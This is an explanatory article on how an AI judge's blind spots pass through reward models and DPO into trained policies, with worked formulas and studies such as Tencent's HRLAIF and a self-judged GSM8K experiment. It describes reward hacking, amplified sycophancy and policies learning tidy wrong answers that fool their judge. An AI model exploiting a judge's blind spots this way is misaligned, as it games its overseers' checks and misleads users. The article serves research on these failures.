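# How an AI judge's blind spots carry over into reward models and the policies trained on them

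## How an AI judge's preferences become a reward

Training a large language model has two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. In post-training, developers shape how the model responds to requests, including whether it answers helpfully, declines dangerous questions, and gets sums right. In much of post-training, the model writes answers, a scoring method rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning terms, the model being trained is the policy and the score is its reward.

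A program can score some tasks, for example by comparing a final number with an answer key or running code against unit tests. No such program exists for a summary or a piece of advice, so developers used to pay people to compare answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Many now use another language model, the judge, to make the comparison, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, attribute the change to the difficulty of scaling up human annotation. The policy learns from all of the judge's verdicts, including the mistaken ones.

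### From a verdict to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) illustrates the process with a record from PRISM, a dataset of human reactions to model answers. A user asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. The user preferred the second answer.

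*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical set-up for having an AI judge make that choice. The judge's prompt contains instructions, the user's question and the two answers, and ends with words such as "Preferred Response=". The developers then read the probabilities that the judge gives to "1" and "2" as the next token. These probabilities become a preference label, a record that one of two answers to a prompt was preferred. This one is a soft label, such as [0.6, 0.4], which keeps the judge's degree of confidence. The label doesn't record why the judge preferred an answer. The answer that correctly names Ramaphosa is also longer and more cautious, and the label doesn't show which of these qualities decided the judge's preference.

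A single label is of little use for training. Developers collect many thousands and fit a reward model to them, a model that gives any answer a single score. They usually build it from a language model by taking off the layer that predicts the next word and putting on one that outputs a number. To get from comparisons to scores they need an assumption about how the two relate, and the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt x and two answers A and B, with r(x, A) and r(x, B) as their scores, it sets

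P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of winning, a one-point lead gives it 73%, and a two-point lead gives it 88%.

Fitting means choosing the scores that make the observed labels most probable. When the label favours A, the loss for that pair is

loss = −log σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ).

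If the reward model scores A two points above B, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores A two points below B, the loss is about 2.13, and training pushes the two scores towards the judge's order. A soft label of [0.6, 0.4] pulls them towards a lead for A of only about 0.4 points.

Both formulas depend only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the predictions unchanged, so, as Liu and colleagues point out, the labels can determine only relative scores. They also consider a simple version where the score is a weighted sum of features of the text. Fitting the model is then a logistic regression on the differences in features between the preferred and rejected answers. Any feature that tends to be higher in the preferred answer can gain weight, even if it has nothing to do with quality. Lee and colleagues call training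 on AI labels a form of distillation, the copying of one model's behaviour into another. A reward model fitted this way approximates the judge's preferences, so it reflects the true quality of answers only as far as those preferences do.

### From a score to a policy

The last step trains the policy to raise the score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as

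maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ ).

Here y is an answer that the policy π produces for prompt x, and π₀ is the model that the policy started from. The second term is the KL penalty, and β sets its strength. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of π₀. Developers include the penalty because a reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it learned from. If the policy produces very different answers, it may find text that gets a high score without being good. Raising the reward by exploiting the reward model's errors, instead of doing the task better, is called reward hacking.

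The objective has an exact solution:

πᵣ(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one. It helps to put numbers in. Suppose the reward model scores a wrong answer one point above a right one. At the optimum, training has multiplied the odds of the wrong answer against the right one by exp(1/β). That is about 2.7 when β is 1, and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Real training runs need not reach the optimum, so nobody should expect to measure exactly these figures. Still, the formula shows that the harm from a scoring error depends on β as well as on the size of the error.

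Some developers now leave the penalty out. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of openly documented models, calls this common practice and says that it led to neither over-optimisation nor unstable training. About four fifths of the prompts in the reinforcement learning for that project's reasoning model were mathematics, code or precisely checkable instructions, so the finding is less reassuring for training in which a judge supplies most of the reward.

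### Two shorter routes

The pipeline so far has two training stages, one for the reward model and one for the policy. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to merge them, direct preference optimisation (DPO). They start from the exact solution above and solve it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log( πᵣ(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x).

The constant Z(x) is very expensive to compute. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in the difference Z(x) cancels. Substituting the rest into the fitting loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

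loss = −log σ( β · log( π(A | x) / π₀(A | x) ) − β · log( π(B | x) / π₀(B | x) ) ).

Each DPO training step makes the preferred answer A more likely and the rejected answer B less likely. The step is larger when the policy favours B more than it did at the start of training. This helps when the label is right, but when the judge has labelled the pair backwards, a policy that has shifted towards the better answer gets a large update towards the worse one. DPO needs no separate reward model, but a reward learned from the same labels is implicit in the ratio of the policy's new probabilities to its old ones.

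Developers can also skip the labels. In direct RLAIF, which Lee and colleagues introduced, the judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10 while the policy trains. The reward is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by how likely the judge is to give each one and rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. This method was meant to address the problem that a reward model learns from the early policy's answers, which the policy's later answers resemble less and less as it changes. In direct RLAIF, the judge rates the current answers. However, this also lets the policy exploit the judge's errors for as long as training lasts, whereas a fixed set of labels contains only the errors that the judge made on that set.

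Even here, the policy often learns from a comparison. *Olmo 3* uses a variant of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the policy writes several answers to a prompt and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If a judge overrates every answer by the same amount, the subtraction cancels the error, so the harm comes from overrating some answers more than others.

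### Where AI feedback came from

RLAIF began with *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers wanted to train an assistant to be harmless without being evasive, and to do so without human labels for harm. They wrote 16 short principles instead. For each pair of answers, a language model received one principle at random and chose the answer that fitted it better. This produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, which the researchers mixed with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. They trained a reward model on the mixture, then trained the policy against that reward model. Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistants as more harmless than those trained on human feedback.

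In that project, the judge's probabilities went close to 0 or 100 percent when it reasoned aloud before choosing, and policies trained on those labels drifted towards extreme responses. The researchers got better behaviour by limiting the probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent. They also found that too much training produced policies that answered harmful prompts too harshly, or that added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies. They attributed this to the policy over-optimising an imperfect score.

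Bai and colleagues did not isolate the effect of AI labels from that of human ones. Lee and colleagues, at Google, compared the two using a pipeline with a separate reward model. On summarisation, human raters preferred the policy trained on AI labels to a baseline without reinforcement learning 71% of the time, against 73% for the policy trained on human labels. When raters compared the two trained policies directly, they preferred each equally often. On harmless dialogue, raters judged 88% of the AI-feedback policy's replies harmless, against 76% for the human-feedback policy and 64% for the baseline. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

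The paper's best judge agreed with human preferences on summaries 78% of the time, about as often as human annotators agree with each other on that data (73–77%). A much smaller judge agreed only 62.7% of the time, but raters still preferred a policy trained on its labels to the baseline 68% of the time. Using the small judge's ratings directly as the reward raised that to 74%. So a judge that is wrong fairly often can still improve a policy on average. But we can learn little from an average about the particular questions the judge gets wrong, and the paper warns that biases may pass from the judge into the labels and grow stronger in the policy.

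### How developers use judges now

The recipe in *Olmo 3* uses both of the shorter routes. For the models meant for everyday chat, part of the DPO data came from a GPT judge that compared answers from a pool of models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that this part contained 125,000 pairs. For another 125,000 pairs, the developers used no judge and took a large model's answer as the preferred one and a small model's as the rejected one.

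The judged pairs did not work well at first. The team replaced the judge, GPT-4o, with the newer GPT-4.1 and used stronger models to write the answers, but the average benchmark score was 55.4, against 55.5 with the older preference data. It rose to 57.4 when the team always included weak models' answers in the pool and used the worst answer as the rejected one. The team attributes the earlier result to a lack of contrast between the paired answers. Wide gaps in quality also make a judge's choice easier, which may account for some of the gain.

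In the reinforcement learning that followed, a second judge, the open model Qwen3 32B, scored chat answers from 0 to 1, and the score was used directly as the reward. For some prompts the judge was given a reference answer to compare with, while for others it was a reference-free judge, given only the question and the answer.

Reports from 2026 describe judges in the same position, usually called "generative reward models", which are language models that reason about an answer before scoring it. For tasks without a checkable result, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses one to estimate the chance that a new answer beats a fixed reference. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the judge compares every pair of answers sampled for a prompt, and the developers adjust the reward to favour brevity. Its training method largely follows that of *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), which cites earlier work in which such judges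 generalised better than Bradley–Terry reward models and so lowered the risk of reward hacking.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes furthest, dropping single-score reward models for hard-to-verify tasks. Instead, the policy network grades its own answers against written rubrics, and training improves its answering and grading together. Its developers report very robust scoring with only a small set of human annotations. But because one network does both jobs, a false belief in it could affect both the answer and the grade.

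### Kinds of judge error

How much an AI judge's wrong verdicts matter depends on whether they follow a pattern. Random errors tend to weaken a preference in the labels without reversing it. Suppose a sound judge would choose A over B 90% of the time, and noise flips one label in five regardless of content. A's share of the labels falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. A's lead in fitted reward shrinks from 2.2 points to about 1.0, but A stays ahead, and with more labels the reward model can estimate that lead more precisely.

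A blind spot is a kind of answer on which the judge is wrong in a consistent direction or cannot tell good from bad. For example, a judge might consistently favor answers that repeat the false claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. More labels from that judge would only reinforce the error in the reward model. Where the judge cannot tell good answers from bad, its labels don't teach the reward model to penalize the bad ones.

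Judge bias is a consistent preference for a feature other than quality, like a teacher's preference for neat handwriting, which raises the grades of good and bad essays alike. Language model judges are commonly biased by an answer's length and its resemblance to their own text. Some biases are easy to remove. Lee and colleagues found that judges, especially small ones, were swayed by which answer came first, so they ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. This works because the order can be changed without changing the answers. Rearranging the prompt doesn't remove a length bias, because each answer's length stays the same.

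A judge that passes or fails single answers can make two kinds of error. It can pass a wrong answer (a false accept), which rewards the policy for that answer in training, or fail a right one (a false reject), which withholds the reward. Counting these errors requires ground truth, meaning correctness established without the judge, by an answer key, unit tests or careful human checking. Agreement with ordinary human preferences is a weaker standard, since people may have the same preferences as the judge.

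Accuracy alone doesn't show which kind of error a judge makes. If 50 of 100 answers are right, a judge that rejects ten of the right ones and a judge that accepts ten of the wrong ones are both 90% accurate, but only the second rewards the policy for wrong answers.

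## Why the reward model learns no penalty for errors the judge misses

Take two summaries of an article that are identical except that one gives a wrong date. A developer asks a judge to compare many pairs like this and fits a reward model to the labels. Let q be the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the flawed answer, and let Δ be the flawed answer's score minus the sound answer's score. Averaged over the pairs, the Bradley–Terry loss is

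loss = −q · log σ(Δ) − (1 − q) · log σ(−Δ).

The slope of this loss with respect to Δ is σ(Δ) − q. Training moves Δ until the slope reaches zero, which happens when σ(Δ) = q. At that point the reward model predicts that the flawed answer will win exactly as often as the judge chose it. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph on a family of generative models, describes reward-model training in the same way. Solving for Δ gives

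Δ = log( q / (1 − q) ),

which is the log-odds of the judge's preference.

If the judge misses the wrong date and nothing else favors either summary, it picks each one half the time. Then q is 0.5, the log-odds are zero, and the reward model gives both summaries the same score. If the scores started equal, the slope was already zero and training never pushed them apart.

Often the judge has another reason to prefer one answer. An invented statistic can make an answer look more thorough, and the next section describes other ways wrong answers look right. If the judge picks the flawed answer 60% of the time, Δ is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The policy then gets about 0.41 points more reward for the error, even if the judge preferred only the polish that came with it.

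Most judges catch a given kind of error some of the time. Suppose a judge detects it in a fraction d of pairs, always prefers the sound answer when it does, and otherwise guesses. It prefers the sound answer with probability

d + (1 − d)/2 = (1 + d)/2,

and the penalty for the error is log( (1 + d)/(1 − d) ). Accuracy on such pairs therefore overstates detection. A judge that chooses correctly 60% of the time has noticed the error in only 20% of pairs, and one that chooses correctly 75% of the time has noticed it in half. The picture is worse if the judge leans towards the flawed answer whenever it misses the error. With a 60% lean, it has to catch the error in one pair out of six just to bring the bonus down to zero.

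### From the score to the error rate

Training to the optimum of the objective multiplies the policy's odds of giving the flawed answer instead of the sound one by exp(Δ/β). Suppose the policy makes the error in 10% of its answers before training, which is odds of 1 to 9. The table gives its error rate after training, for four judges and two strengths of the KL penalty.

| Judge picks the flawed answer | Δ | Error rate at β = 1 | Error rate at β = 0.1 |
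|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | +0.41 | 14% | 86% |
| 50% | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 45% | −0.20 | 8% | 1.5% |
| 10% | −2.20 | 1% | practically 0 |

When the judge is indifferent to an error, changing the strength of the KL penalty (β) has no effect on it, because the reward doesn't depend on it. In the other rows, a smaller β magnifies the judge's preference. A judge that catches the error in only one pair out of ten (the 45% row) barely reduces it at β = 1 but reduces it substantially at β = 0.1. At low β, a judge that slightly prefers the error turns an occasional fault into the policy's usual behaviour.

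*Constitutional AI* keeps label probabilities between 40 and 60 percent. If the reward model fits these labels perfectly, the reward gap between two responses is at most 0.41 points. This cap limits the damage when the judge is confidently wrong, but it also limits the penalty for errors the judge clearly detects.

When the judge's verdict is itself the reward, no log-odds are involved, but errors the judge misses still go unpenalized. Yue and Vance (2026) used a judge this way in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, with a KL weight of 0.2, and a wrong answer that the judge accepted received the same reward as a right one.

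*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a more general version of the argument. The paper studies sycophancy, the tendency of a model to endorse a user's false belief, with human raters, but the algebra is the same for an AI judge. On a given prompt, some answers agree with the false belief and others correct it. Comparing two answers of the same kind doesn't show how the two groups compare, so only mixed pairs, with one answer of each kind, can create a reward gap between the groups. If the Bradley–Terry model can represent the raters' preferences, agreeing answers get a higher average reward exactly when the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, averaged over mixed pairs, are positive.

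Whether the reward model penalises agreement depends on the average log-odds across pairs, not on how many pairs the agreeing answer wins. Suppose raters pick the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine mixed pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth. The average log-odds are about −0.09, so the reward model slightly penalises agreement even though raters usually prefer it in nine of the ten pairs. A judge that is mildly wrong in most cases can therefore still produce the right penalty if it is right and very sure in a few others.

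This average determines which way the policy drifts only when the KL penalty is strong. As the penalty weakens, the highest-scoring answers count for more, and a few flawed answers that completely fool the rater can outweigh the rest. The size of the drift also depends on how often the policy shows the bad behaviour before training. Shapira and colleagues' formula contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is that starting rate, so training has little to amplify if the policy almost never endorses the false belief at the start.

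They tested the predicted direction on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30–40% of prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept only the one with the highest reward. Drawing more answers made the selected answer more likely to be sycophantic on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less likely on the others. The scores used to divide the prompts came from a different model's answers, so the division didn't guarantee this result. However, the result comes from selecting among answers, not from training the model further.

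Training rarely reaches the optimum that these formulas describe. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed how a policy gets there, using a simplified model with one prompt and exact gradients. When the possible answers are unrelated to one another, training raises an answer's score inside the policy (its logit) at a rate of

π(y) × ( r(y) − average reward ),

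where π(y) is the current probability of the answer. An overrated answer that the policy almost never gives therefore has little influence on a run of ordinary length. Nor does an overrated answer usually gain ground if its score is still below the average. Some errors even help: marking down a common, mediocre answer can stop the policy from settling on it before it finds a better one.

The same formula implies a risk when the judge is indifferent between a flawed answer and a sound one. If both earn the same above-average reward, the probability of the more common one rises faster. The 10% in the table stays at 10% because the KL penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. Without that penalty, equal scores can entrench whichever answer the policy already tends to give, which on some questions will be the wrong one.

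### Why more labels from the same judge do not help

If the judge is indifferent and the developer has 100 labels for a kind of pair, the fitted gap has a standard error of about 0.2 points. With 10,000 labels, the standard error falls to 0.02. The extra labels bring the estimate closer to the judge's own log-odds, which are zero. For the judge with the 60% preference, they make the estimate of the bonus more precise.

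Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, followed a shift of this kind from the labels into the policy. They hypothesise that human raters who work under strain come to prefer different answers, and they use invented numbers to show what would happen next. Suppose strain affects 20% of the labels and raises the preference for one type of answer by 15 percentage points. The overall preference rises by 0.2 × 15, or 3 points. If it was 50% before, it is now 53%, and the fitted reward gap grows by

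ln(0.53/0.47) − ln(0.50/0.50) ≈ 0.12.

At the policy's optimum, this multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by exp(0.12/β), which is 1.13 at β = 1 and 3.3 at β = 0.1. This factor doesn't depend on the number of labels.

The starting preference does matter. Moving a preference from 95% to 98% is also a three-point shift, but it changes the reward gap by about 0.95, roughly eight times as much. Small distortions in labels therefore change the reward gap most when the labels are already near certainty.

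Collecting labels from many people helps when their biases point in different directions, but less when they share a bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, can provide as much information as 48 independent raters. This correlation affects only the precision of the estimate and does not change the bias the raters share. A developer who uses a single AI judge in effect has one rater for the whole dataset, so no other rater's errors can offset the judge's.

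The training loss has no means of telling a mistaken label from a good one. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, make this explicit for reward models trained on ratings of single answers. If the label for an input is wrong with probability ρ, the expected loss is

(1 − ρ) × (loss against the true label) + ρ × (loss against wrong labels).

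Minimising the total means fitting the wrong labels too, and where ρ is high they dominate.

Pan and colleagues also estimated how many labels in common datasets are wrong, flagging 6% in UltraFeedback, where the labels come from a language model, and 39% in HH-RLHF, where they come from people. These figures don't show that the AI labels are more accurate, because the researchers used Cleanlab, a program that looks for labels that conflict with a model's predictions. If a judge makes the same mistake every time, a model trained on its labels will predict the mistake, and the program will find no conflict. Inconsistent errors are easier to find and also less harmful. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a strong model learned to ignore a weak labeller's unpredictable errors but gained little when the errors were easy to imitate.

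Even where the judge is indifferent, a reward model may develop a crude preference of its own. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on human comparisons after swapping half of the labels at random, which made the labels no more informative than coin flips. The scores still tended to rise with the length of the answer, with a correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.16 for a reward model trained on clean labels. If flawed answers are also longer, the reward model could therefore reward the policy for errors towards which the judge was neutral.

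### When related errors can teach the penalty

A reward model computes scores from features of the text rather than storing a separate score for every answer, so labels on one kind of answer affect the scores of others. The model can learn a penalty for errors the judge misses only through this effect, from labels on other kinds of answers.

Suppose a judge catches wrong dates in short answers, preferring the correct version 90% of the time, but misses them in long answers and picks the correct version only 50% of the time. The training data has equal numbers of short and long pairs. If the reward model has a single feature for "contains a wrong date", that feature must have the same weight in every pair. The correct answer wins 70% of the time overall, so the fitted penalty is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 points. This penalty also applies to long answers, so the reward model improves on the judge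 there. But if the reward model can also represent the combination of a wrong date and a long answer, it can fit the labels better with a penalty of 2.20 for short answers and zero for long ones, which copies the judge's blind spot exactly.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) prove a similar result for classifiers in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. A student model corrects its labeller when it can't reproduce the labeller's mistakes without making errors elsewhere. This requires that the wrongly labelled examples have many correctly labelled neighbours, and that the student usually gives neighbours the same label.

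In their example, a labeller calls a review positive if it contains the word "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can match these labels perfectly by putting all its weight on those two words, but it then learns nothing about other reviews. A student built on a pretrained model's representation of whole sentences did better than the rules that labelled its data, and did reasonably well on reviews containing neither word.

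The theory assumes that the labeller is wrong on fewer than half of the examples in each class it covers. A blind spot can easily break the conditions for correction. If the judge misses every error of a certain kind, and the errors it catches look quite different, the missed errors have no correctly labelled neighbours that the penalty could spread from.

A pretrained reward model may well contain the knowledge needed to recognise an error the judge misses. In the mathematical model of *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a student can't learn a feature from the labels of a teacher that lacks it. The student may retain the feature from pretraining, but too much training on those labels can make it forget the feature. *Trust Functions* (2026) likewise attributes the limits of weak supervision to errors the student copies and to relevant features missing from the labels.

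Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, measured how far reward models improve on their labellers. They trained small reward models on the original labels of six preference datasets, used them to relabel further data, and trained larger reward models on the new labels. The experiment involved no policy. Across two model families, the larger model was more accurate than its labeller on the same dataset in nine of twelve cases, with differences ranging from 3.1 percentage points worse to 4.9 points better.

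The gains didn't carry over reliably to other data. One Llama model trained on UltraFeedback prompts beat its labeller by 5.8 points on a second helpfulness dataset but by only 0.6 on a third. So some correction happens, but it is usually modest. A developer also can't tell from overall accuracy whether the larger model fixed a particular blind spot or just made fewer scattered mistakes.

### A full pipeline at Tencent

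In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues at Tencent (2024) followed the problem through every stage, from the judge's labels to human ratings of the trained policy. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, a much weaker model than developers would choose now. The policy was a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2, with additional training in Chinese and English.

The researchers collected about 18,500 prompts and nine answers to each, some from the policy and similar models and others from different models, including GPT-4. The judge compared answers in pairs, explained its reasoning, and scored each answer from 1 to 10. It judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the scores. They then trained a separate reward model on the resulting preference labels and trained the policy against it using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm,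 with a KL penalty.

Human evaluators checked 500 pairs from each main category. The judge's preference was right 78% of the time on open questions, 57% on a mixed group of reasoning, reading and summarising tasks, 56% on mathematics, and 48% on multiple-choice questions, which is slightly worse than chance. The judge tended to give higher scores to detailed, well-presented answers, whether or not they were correct.

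If the mistakes were spread evenly across the pairs in each category, these rates would correspond to a reward for the better answer that is about 1.27 points higher than for the worse one on open questions, 0.22 higher on mathematics and 0.07 lower on multiple choice. The multiple-choice pairs gave the reward model practically nothing from which to learn that the correct option is better.

Held-out accuracy, the usual check on a reward model, did not reveal the problem. The reward model agreed with 85.03% of the judge's labels on data held out from training. A second reward model, trained on the corrected labels described below, agreed with 85.72% of its own held-out labels. The two figures are almost the same, although human evaluators endorsed 59% of the original labels and 68% of the corrected ones. Held-out accuracy measured how well each reward model reproduced its labels, whether or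 not those labels were correct.

The team then asked outside annotators to rate answers to 240 new prompts, 20 in each of 12 categories, without telling them which model wrote each answer. The annotators chose the better answer in each pair and judged whether each answer was satisfactory, meaning honest, harmless and helpful.

| Policy | Satisfactory answers | Win rate against the starting policy |
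|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 62.92% | 50% |
| AI feedback, early in training | 62.50% | 51.45% |
| AI feedback, middle | 58.33% | 58.13% |
| AI feedback, late | 54.58% | 54.37% |
| Corrected labels, middle | 65.00% | 56.87% |

By the middle of training, annotators preferred the new policy's answers to the old one's, but the share of satisfactory answers had dropped by 4.58 percentage points. Li and colleagues read the cases and found that the new policy won mostly by better presenting answers that were already acceptable. When asked for the cost of a $25 haircut with a 15% tip, both policies answered $28.75, but the new one won because it showed its working. When asked for the next line of a classical Chinese poem, the new policy added a long commentary that described the poem inaccurately, and the annotators marked the answer unsatisfactory.

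The average score on four standard benchmarks, covering Chinese and English knowledge, mathematics and coding, also fell, from 47.26 before reinforcement learning to 39.42 after 360 steps. Much of this drop may reflect a change in format rather than a loss of ability. The coding test requires code with no explanation, but the trained policy kept adding commentary around its code, which stopped the code from running, and its score fell almost to zero. The policy had scored about 30 on the coding test at the checkpoint with the run's highest four-test average, and a fall from there to nearly zero lowers the average by more than seven points. The policy's mathematics score improved a little, even though the labels were barely better than chance.

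To repair the labels, the team gave the judge the standard answers to mathematics and multiple-choice questions, so it only had to check whether each response matched. Correct responses automatically beat incorrect ones. If both responses were correct, the judge compared the quality of their reasoning. If both were incorrect, the pair contributed nothing to the loss. Label accuracy rose to 82% on multiple choice and 80% on mathematics, and labelling costs rose by about 9%.

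With the corrected labels, the benchmark average was 47.31 after 360 steps, almost unchanged from the start, and satisfaction was 2.08 points higher than before reinforcement learning. The reward also rose more slowly, particularly on mathematics and multiple choice. Li and colleagues suspect that high rewards are harder to get from a reward model that is better at checking answers.

The human results are less firm than the percentages suggest, because on 240 prompts the 4.58-point fall is only 11 answers and the 2.08-point rise is five. Multiple choice, where the labels improved most, went from 12 satisfactory answers out of 20 to 11 with the original labels and 15 with the corrected ones. Mathematics stayed at five out of 20 under all three policies, although its labels had improved almost as much. Most of the losses came in tasks such as classification, extraction and summarising, where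 the team had no answer key and did not change the labelling method. The policy trained on corrected labels lost fewer answers in those tasks too.

The corrected run also included about 1,000 extra prompts meant to make the policy safer, which may account for two additional satisfactory answers in the safety category. These prompts don't explain the benchmark improvement, because the best average was slightly higher without them (47.80 against 47.51). The team didn't repeat the human ratings for the run without them.

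Longer training eventually lowered the benchmark scores with either set of labels, while the reward kept rising. Li and colleagues attributed this to details that the judge could not check and the reward model therefore never learned to check. They expected replacing the judge with GPT-4, then the strongest model, to reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

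## Why judges accept wrong answers that look right

The judge in the Tencent study had no answer key, and it tended to favour detailed, well-presented answers. Without a key, a judge can miss an error because its prompt lacks the information needed to spot it, or because the judge has too little knowledge of the subject. It can also miss errors in problems it can solve, if it approves the answer without working the problem out.

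### Errors the judge has no means of checking

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example of a judge missing a mistake because it lacked information. A user asked an assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that the cost could not be worked out from them. This was wrong, because the first passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, but the reply was fluent and cautious, and nothing in its wording revealed the mistake. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the researchers also gave the judge the passages, it flagged the reply because of the range in the first passage.

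A better judge did not make up for missing source documents. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of ten or more, on a benchmark of claims to be checked against source documents. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

The judge can also lack the knowledge needed to recognize a wrong answer. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had finance professionals write 160 questions with reference answers, and added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Six language models answered all 200 questions, and human experts marked the 1,200 answers. Five of the models then acted as judges, choosing between a right and a wrong answer to the same question. The researchers measured each judge's agreement with the experts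 using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Judge | Kappa on questions it had answered correctly | Kappa on questions it had got wrong | The same, with a human-written answer to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

The questions a model gets wrong are probably also harder to judge. But the judges did well on those questions once they had a correct answer to compare with, so most of the deficit seems to come from not knowing the answer.

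Judges that don't know the answer seem to err towards acceptance. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small judges, found that 60–65% of the errors of its three best judges were false accepts, although that share also depends on how many of the answers were wrong. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), models gave credit to wrong physics answers that looked structurally plausible. Supplying the correct solution removed 85% of these errors, but the number of right answers wrongly marked down because they were in an unexpected form rose from 9 to 12.

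### A model trained on its own verdicts

Grade-school mathematics avoids both kinds of missing information, since the question contains everything needed and a current model can usually solve it. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used problems from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers, to study what happens when a policy trains on the verdicts of a reference-free judge. Qwen3 4B, a small open model from Alibaba, was both the main policy and the judge.

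In each round, the policy wrote four answers to each of 128 questions. The judge scored every answer between 0 and 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as a pass. Zhou then paired passing and failing answers to the same question and trained the policy on these pairs with DPO. Zhou measured the policy's true accuracy on other questions with an exact-match check against the answer key. This check was not available to the judge or used in training.

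Zhou also deliberately made the policy worse at mathematics by switching off its usual reasoning and requiring it to return only a final answer and a brief trace in a fixed format. This produced many wrong answers to problems with known solutions. Accuracy on the 1,319 test questions was only 20.9%, but the judge passed 71.6% of the answers even before training.

After self-play, the judge passed 93.8% of the answers, averaged over three runs, while accuracy was 20.2%. In longer runs of five rounds, the pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy remained roughly flat.

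Some arithmetic shows where the gap comes from. The judge passes right answers except for its false rejects, and it passes wrong answers at its false-accept rate, so

pass rate = accuracy × (1 − false-reject rate) + (1 − accuracy) × false-accept rate.

Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives

pass rate − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × false-accept rate − accuracy × false-reject rate.

Before training, 20.9% of the policy's answers were right. The judge accepted 65.1% of the wrong answers and rejected 3.6% of the right ones, so its acceptance rate exceeded the policy's accuracy by 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or about 51 percentage points. This gap is largest when the judge accepts every answer, and then it equals 1 − accuracy. For this policy the maximum was 79 points, and self-play raised the gap to 73.5.

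If accuracy is measured at the same time as the pass rate, no experiment could exceed the ceiling that Zhou calls a falsifiable bound, because a pass rate cannot exceed 100%. The informative result is how close training came to the ceiling.

The same figures suggest how the policy learned to write convincing errors. About seven in ten of the answers that passed before training were wrong. If the training questions were similar, many of the DPO pairs compared a wrong answer that had passed with a wrong answer that had failed. Such a pair shows the policy which mistakes the judge accepts, but not how to get the sum right.

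Because the judge and the policy were the same model, the judge might have become more lenient as the policy trained. Zhou tested this by keeping the original judge fixed. On a sample of 128 questions, its false-accept rate still rose from 65% to 89%, while the number of wrong answers barely changed. The wrong answers it accepted after training were shorter on average than before, and tidily laid out with faulty arithmetic. In another control, Zhou used the answer key instead of the judge to choose the pairs. The judge's gap then moved by less than one point and accuracy rose by about three points, so the inflation came from the judge's verdicts and not from DPO itself.

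### How seeing an answer sways the judge

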